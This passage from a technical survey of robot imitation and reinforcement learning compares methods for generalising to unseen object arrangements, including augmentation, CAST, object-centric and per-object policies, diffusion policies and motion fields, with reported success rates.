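Some programs keep the recorded movements and change the background, textures, lighting or surrounding objects in the images. Xue and colleagues cite an early example, GenAug (2023), and explain that image generators of this kind are poor at moving objects to new positions because they handle changes of perspective badly. GeniWorld includes new object positions but relies on a person for the movements.

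Even simple changes to the training images can help a policy in unfamiliar surroundings. Ameperosa and colleagues tested the tomato sauce task with added objects that were absent from the training scenes. The success rate was 22.3% without augmentation, 81.3% with random colour changes and 81.7% with random cropping. But cropping lowered the success rate in familiar scenes from 76.3% to 46.7%. Random colour changes would also harm performance in the block-stacking task, where colour shows which block comes next.

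Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, tested more recent image generators on real robots. One generator produced new camera angles, and another changed the lighting and added objects. The researchers compared both generators with their own method, which trains the policy's image encoder to recognise the same scene under different conditions. This training uses simulated images and photographs of real scenes without robot movement.

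Their method did about 40 percentage points better than plain behaviour cloning and 18 points better than using the generated images. This implies that using the generated images improved on behaviour cloning by about 22 points. The generator worked for changes of around 30 degrees in the camera angle but failed at larger ones.

Editing images can pair each recorded layout with many backgrounds, lighting conditions and camera angles. This could remove a correlation like the one between viewpoint and task that π0 wrongly relied on. But the task objects stay as they were recorded, so a closed cabinet is still closed in every edited image. Adding an object to the image changes the layout slightly, but the recorded action is still right only if the new object is out of the way.

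### Changing the instruction

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds other tasks that the robot could have done in a recorded scene, so that a policy cannot infer its task from the image alone. For example, a robot that drove straight along a path could instead have turned right at an orange table.

In CAST, a large model that processes images and text proposes a new instruction at points where the robot's behaviour changed, along with a matching short command such as "turn right". A smaller policy trained on the recordings then generates the next few actions for that command. This policy is less likely to ignore its commands because the researchers derived them directly from the recorded movements.

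Let o be the image, ℓ the instruction, a the action and c the short command. Since c depends only on the action, the information that the instruction gives about the action has a lower bound:

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o).

If each image occurs with only one short command, the right side of the bound is zero. If four commands are equally likely and the instruction determines which one is correct, the right side is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and a policy can't predict the action well without using the instruction. Glossop and colleagues present this as motivation, since the bound does not guarantee that a trained policy will follow instructions.

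CAST was tested with 27 navigation instructions in three real places. The added examples raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, roughly doubling it. On a robot arm, the success rate also doubled when there were other objects the robot could have chosen. Without such objects, policies trained with and without the added examples did about equally well, as one would expect if CAST helps by making the policy depend on the instruction.

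Human judges accepted only about 70% of the new pairs of instructions and movements, and some of the movements would probably have ended in a collision. No simulator filtered out such movements, but the policy still avoided collisions well in the tests, perhaps because most of its data came from real driving.

CAST widens the joint support of instructions and scenes. In the earlier table with two jobs and two cabinet states, it could fill both empty cells by adding the kettle job to scenes with the cabinet open and the microwave job to scenes with it closed. To do this, it needs a smaller policy that can produce the right movements in those scenes. CAST adds no images of what happens after the new actions, so its examples show how to begin the other task but not how to continue it. When a person walked in front of the navigation robot, its success rate fell from 63% to about 40%, often because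 it avoided the person and then did not return to its task. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the missing images may be one reason.

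## Alternatives to widening the data

All the methods described so far change the training data, not the policy network. The meta-reviewer of CoDA asked why the learning algorithm should not use the independence of objects directly, and several groups have built policies that try to do this. The joint support of the training data stays as narrow as before, so the robustness has to come from the policy.

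### One network for every object

An ordinary policy network has separate weights for each place in its input list, so what it learns about a cube in the first place does not carry over to a cube in the second. Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control*, tried two designs that treat the objects as a set. Both give each object i a short list of its own,

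yᵢ = (u, eᵢ, gᵢ),

which contains the robot's state u, the object's state eᵢ and the object's goal gᵢ.

The simpler design, *Deep Sets*, computes the action as

a = ρ(φ(y₁) + φ(y₂) + … + φ(y_N)).

One network, φ, processes each object separately, and a second network, ρ, turns the sum of φ's outputs into an action. The order of the objects therefore makes no difference, and their number can change. The output of φ for one cube also doesn't depend on where the other cubes are. An ordinary network would have to learn this from data, for example from thousands of recordings with the objects swapped.

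The other design uses *self-attention*, in which the features of each object become a weighted average over all the objects:

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ.

Here vⱼ summarises object j, and wᵢⱼ is a learned weight for how much object j matters to object i. The weighting suits tasks such as stacking, where objects affect one another. It does not guarantee independence, because an irrelevant object can still have a weight above zero, as with the attention-based masks in CoDA.

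Zhou and colleagues prove that if reordering the objects along with their goals changes neither the physics nor the reward, it does not change the best action either, so building this symmetry into the network excludes no good policy. But symmetry is weaker than independence. Suppose a robot has to lift one of the four aligned cubes described earlier, and the other three are interchangeable. The target cube can occupy any of five positions, and the other three can be arranged in 35 distinct ways, which reduces the 625 layouts to 5 × 35 = 175. The training data still contain only five of these, or 3%. In the other 170, φ receives inputs it saw in training, but ρ receives sums it did not, and its response again depends on how it extrapolates.

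In simulation, the structured policies did much better than the ordinary one. With 5,000 demonstrations of pushing three cubes to their targets, behaviour cloning almost never succeeded with an ordinary network and almost always succeeded with self-attention. In another test, policies trained by reinforcement learning on pushing two cubes and on stacking had to push one cube into place and stack another on top of it. Self-attention succeeded in 60% of trials and the ordinary network in 5%, though the ordinary network had managed more than 35% on the training tasks.

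The main pushing tests favoured these designs because the researchers had switched off collisions between cubes, so the cubes could affect one another only through the gripper.

### Adding more objects

Later structured policies work from camera images and learn from fixed datasets. *EC-Diffuser* (2024) presents a behaviour-cloning policy that finds objects in images without labels and uses a diffusion model to generate actions and the objects' future states. Both the division into objects and the diffusion model were necessary in a task with three cubes. The full policy succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 1% without the division into objects and zero with objects but no diffusion.

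The same policy completed an average of 3.0 out of four jobs in Franka Kitchen, compared with 2.4 for the best method without object structure. However, the goals came from the recordings, so this result provides little evidence about performance on unseen combinations.

Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, combine offline reinforcement learning with a diffusion model that proposes intermediate goals. In a task with three cubes, a proposed goal changes 1.4 of them on average, while a goal from a model without object structure changes almost all of them. Moving one cube is usually easier for the policy than moving several. They argue that object structure reduces the need to cover whole configurations, provided that the data cover the individual factors well.

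In their own tests and those in *EC-Diffuser*, policies were trained with three cubes and tested with up to six. The last column shows the success rate that six cubes would have if each cube were as easy to place as it was with three, and each placement succeeded or failed independently.

| Policy and measure | Three cubes | Six cubes | Six, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EC-Diffuser*, share of cubes placed | 88.6% | 71.1% | 88.6% |
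| Haramati and colleagues, whole task, exact positions | 82.5% | 25.7% | 68% |
| Haramati and colleagues, whole task, images | 64.3% | 9.5% | 41% |

Both methods transfer to more cubes to some extent, but the additional cubes make the others harder to place.

Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026), in *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, argue that a policy that reads all the objects struggles in scenes with more objects because each added object takes its input further out of distribution. Their method, WAVE, takes a policy that can move a single object, keeps its weights fixed, and adds two networks. The first picks the next object, and the policy receives a scene containing only that object. The second reads the surroundings and adjusts the policy's inputs and actions, for example to steer the arm around a stack. It scores each neighbour separately and keeps only the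 lowest scores, so a neighbour 5 cm away has the same effect in a scene of three cubes as in one of thirty.

After training with one to seven cubes, a simulated gantry robot built stacks in at least 92% of trials with up to 20 cubes and in 48% with 30. Without the new networks, the old policy succeeded in 17% of trials with two cubes and in none with three. A self-attention policy trained from scratch failed with two cubes, so the comparison does not show how well such a policy would extrapolate if its training had succeeded.

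The robot still knocked more placed cubes out of position as crowding increased, with the average per attempt rising from 0.17 with three cubes to 0.64 with thirty. The method also needs a target pose for every object. Both new networks learned by practising with several cubes, which is not possible with a fixed dataset.

### A separate policy for each object

von Hartz, Schweizer and colleagues (2025), in *MSG*, go further and train a separate policy for each relevant object. Each policy learns where the gripper should be relative to its own object. At run time, a program converts the predictions to shared coordinates and combines them as a product:

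p(x | all objects) ∝ p(x | object 1) · p(x | object 2) · …

Suppose one policy places the gripper at 40 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and another places it at 30 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm. If both predictions are Gaussian, their product weights the two positions by 1 and 1/9 and puts the gripper at 39 cm, close to the more certain prediction. Each policy receives only its own object's position, so a new pair of positions is not a new input for either policy.

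The product assumes that the objects provide independent information about the right movement. It also needs suitable weights, because the policies generate samples and do not directly output a measure of certainty. The table gives average success rates on simulated tasks with ten demonstrations each.

| Policy | Single-object tasks | Multi-object tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, fixed coordinates | 57% | 24% |
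| One policy, object coordinates | 71% | 45% |
| Combined policies, equal weights | 76% | 39% |
| Combined policies, weights learned from the demonstrations | 89% | 60% |
| Combined policies, weights from a fixed schedule | 88% | 65% |

The schedule gives the first policy a weight of (1 − p)⁴, where p is the estimated progress through the movement. Halfway through, this weight is 6%. Using this schedule requires knowing that the second object matters more towards the end. With equal weights, the combination did worse on multi-object tasks than a single policy in object coordinates. On a real robot, the fixed schedule gave 86% success over four tasks, compared with 60% for the single policy.

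Learning the weights from demonstrations removes the need for a schedule but brings back the need for varied data. In one task, a phone and its base always stand in the same position relative to each other. Von Hartz and colleagues note that both objects are then about equally informative when the robot puts the phone down. The recordings do not show which object the movement should follow. If somebody moved the base 20 cm from its usual place beside the phone, the predictions of two equally certain policies would be 20 cm apart, and the product would put the gripper halfway between them.

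For longer tasks, separate policies can run one after another. Rana, Abou-Chakra and colleagues (*Learning from 10 Demos*, 2025) train a policy for each part of a task in the coordinates of that part's object, and switch to the next policy when the current one estimates that its part is finished. *GraphPoint* (2026) uses a similar progress estimate with a graph that keeps the gripper, the object it is moving and the reference object separate. Both approaches allow new sequences of familiar parts, but someone still has to divide the task into parts correctly.

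### Diffusion policies and mixed traffic

Duan and colleagues use a diffusion model as the policy and do not divide it by object. The model generates a short sequence of future states and actions, and the robot or game character carries out the first action. The model also receives a label for the type of each element in the scene.

In the driving test, a car must cross a simulated roundabout with four other vehicles. During training, these are either all cars or all bicycles, with equal probability, and at test time they are mixed. Two types in four places give 16 arrangements, and training includes only two of them. The recorded drives came from two reinforcement learning policies, one trained among cars and the other among bicycles, and all were successful. The table compares the results in mixed traffic.

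| Policy | Parameters | Crashes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, small network | 0.08 million | 37.7 | 7.50 |
| Behaviour cloning, large network | 13.9 million | 37.3 | 7.71 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 0.15 million | 36.0 | 8.19 |
| Diffusion with labels | 13.5 million | 20.0 | 8.81 |

The diffusion policy had 44% fewer crashes than PPO, which had learned by driving in the training traffic. Network size does not explain the difference, because the large behaviour-cloning network performed barely better than the small one.

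The second test used the battle game StarCraft, with three types of unit. Training teams had only one type, and test teams were random mixtures. With five units on each side, the success rate of a cooperative version of PPO fell from 58% to 26%. Replacing the controller of one unit with the diffusion policy raised it to 32%, but the standard errors were five and four points, so the six-point gain could easily be chance. The evidence is better with three units per side, where success fell from 63% to 42% and recovered to 49%, with standard errors of two points. Replacing the controllers of more than one unit made the five-unit team worse, which Duan and colleagues attribute to lost coordination and the unfamiliar behaviour of the new teammates.

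These results depend on the labels. Without them, the diffusion policy reduced the three-unit team's success to 28%, well below PPO alone. The simulators report the type of every vehicle or unit, and a program extracts these types for the network. On a real road, a perception system would have to identify each vehicle correctly in combinations that it might not have seen either. In a maze test, the extra input was even more informative because the researchers specified three points along the route that the model had to generate.

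### What the diffusion theorem assumes

Duan and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They assume that all states made of known elements, in seen and unseen combinations alike, lie on a flat surface M within the space of all states. They further assume that each denoising step of the trained model shrinks deviations from M and does not mix them with differences along M. Under these assumptions, the model gives every state s a probability density of at least

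p(s) ≥ C · exp(−‖s_M − μ‖² / 2σ_M² − ‖s_⊥‖² / 2σ_⊥²).

Here s_M is the part of the state along M, s_⊥ is the state's deviation from M, and μ is the centre of the model's output. The σ terms set how quickly the bound falls in each direction. An unseen combination on M therefore has a density above zero, and the bound is higher near μ.

The roundabout shows how much the theorem depends on the first assumption. If a car is 0 and a bicycle is 1, the training traffic consists of (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1). The smallest flat surface containing both points is a line, and none of the 14 mixtures lies on it. A model that shrank deviations from that line would push mixed traffic toward uniform traffic. For the theorem to cover the mixtures, M must be larger than the recordings indicate, and the rest of M has to come from the encoding or the network.

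The bound is also weak. It is above zero even for physically impossible states and does not limit how much probability they receive. The constant C can be extremely small, because it shrinks whenever a denoising step stretches some distances more than others. If the most and least stretched distances differ by 10% at each of the 80 steps in the driving test, C falls by a factor of about 2,000 for each number in the state. A model that can generate an unseen state may also still choose the wrong action in it.

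Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their trained model may not meet these assumptions. The driving result is therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

### Moving back to familiar states

Another option is for the robot to leave the unfamiliar state before using the policy. *SID*, presented by Ma, Yu and colleagues at Robotics: Science and Systems in 2026, uses this method. It divides a task into an approach phase, where the gripper moves towards an object, and an execution phase, where it grasps, pours or pulls.

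For the approach, a *motion field* gives a direction of movement for every position and orientation of the gripper relative to the target object. The distance between the current pose and a demonstrated one is

d = √(‖(p − pⱼ)/σ_p‖² + (θ/σ_r)²),

where p and pⱼ are the positions of the object in the wrist camera's coordinates and θ is the angle between its two orientations. The two σ values balance position against rotation. A program finds the nearest demonstrated pose and calculates a step towards it, and a network learns these steps for poses throughout the workspace. The steps shrink as the gripper gets closer. If each one covers a fifth of the remaining distance, a gripper 30 cm away is within 1 cm after 16 steps. The execution policy then takes over.

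A second version of the method keeps checking whether the camera's view is familiar and returns control to the motion field when it is not, for example because somebody has moved the object. The training examples for this check come from artificially shifted views of the demonstrations, so the method uses augmentation, but not to create new arrangements of objects.

In six tasks on a real robot, with two demonstrations and 50 trials per task, this second version succeeded in 86% to 92% of trials from unfamiliar starting positions. The large policy π0.5, fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations per task, succeeded in 64% to 92% of trials from familiar positions but at most 14% from unfamiliar ones. When people disturbed the scene during four of the tasks, the second version still succeeded in 82% to 88% of trials. Without the repeated check, the success rate was 36% to 52%.

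The motion field can compensate for unseen combinations of robot pose and object pose, a kind of gap that CAIAC could not fill in the kitchen. In principle, a motion field could first bring the arm to a familiar pose in front of the sliding cabinet.

The method cannot make an unfamiliar arrangement of objects familiar, because it moves only the robot. If a bottle stands between the gripper and a cup, moving the arm towards a demonstrated pose leaves the bottle in the way, and the method has no model of obstacles. Irrelevant objects cause less trouble, because the execution policy receives only the 3D points of the gripper and the target. With distractor objects added, the method's success rates were 88% and 90% on the two tasks tested.

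Ma and colleagues also combined learned skills into new sequences, such as taking a cup out of a box and hanging it on a rack. The individual skills worked less well in these sequences than in their original tasks, especially picking, because the box partly hid the objects. The method also depends on accurate estimates of the target's pose and assumes the robot can reach a demonstrated approach.

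### Practising on many tasks

A robot that can practise does not have to learn everything from recordings. DAgger uses practice to collect a demonstrator's corrections, while reinforcement learning needs only a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) let π0.5, which began with a success rate of about 30%, practise picking up objects in simulated homes. They varied the number of training tasks from 1 to 144, with 200 attempts at each, so the largest version used 28,800 attempts.

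They compared three ways to learn from these attempts:

- imitate only the successful ones,
- leave the policy unchanged, but train a value function and choose the best of 32 proposed actions, or
- use the value function to change the policy itself.

The two methods with a value function transferred better to new tasks. The largest gains over the original policy were 58 percentage points for familiar objects in unseen scenes and 39 points for unseen objects. Practice provides examples of the robot's own failures and the results of alternatives it might choose, which are missing from a fixed dataset of successful demonstrations.

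Practice is also limited by the variety of tasks and objects it covers. More practice on a single task lowered success with unseen objects, and varying only the scenes hardly helped, even with 16 scenes. Training with spatulas helped with forks and knives, which need a similar grasp. With wine bottles, changing the policy left success at 12%, below the original policy's rate, while choosing among the policy's proposed actions raised success to 44%.

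These tests mostly concern new scenes and new types of object, so they are only indirect evidence about unseen combinations. They also took place entirely in simulation, on tasks where π0.5 already succeeded some of the time.

### Coverage or assumptions

The table lists what each approach would require for a robot to open the microwave in the kitchen with the open cabinet. None of these groups tested this scene, so the entries are inferences from their designs.

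| Approach | What it needs in advance | Cabinet out of the way | Cabinet door in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared network for all objects | a division into objects | may work, depending on extrapolation | no example of a detour |
| Separate policy per object | which objects matter, and when | works if the cabinet has no policy | likely collision |
| Diffusion with labels | the elements present and a suitable encoding | uncertain | uncertain |
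| Motion field | the target, its pose and a clear approach | works | likely collision |
| New practice | a reward, a safe place to practise and varied scenes | learnable | learnable if the door is open during practice |

The first four approaches need fewer recorded combinations because they assume that some combinations do not matter. If the right movement depends only on the microwave and the arm, the data need to cover only combinations of those two. But the recordings cannot show whether this holds when the cabinet is open. Practice can test the assumption, but only by collecting the missing data.

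Swapping relies on a similar assumption but can apply it more selectively. A mask can allow a swap while the arm is far from the cabinet and forbid it when the two might touch, whereas a policy that never receives the cabinet's position ignores it in both cases. That policy is exactly independent of the cabinet, while a network trained on swapped recordings learns this independence only approximately. Withholding the cabinet's position is therefore better if the cabinet never matters, but riskier if its door can swing into the arm's path.
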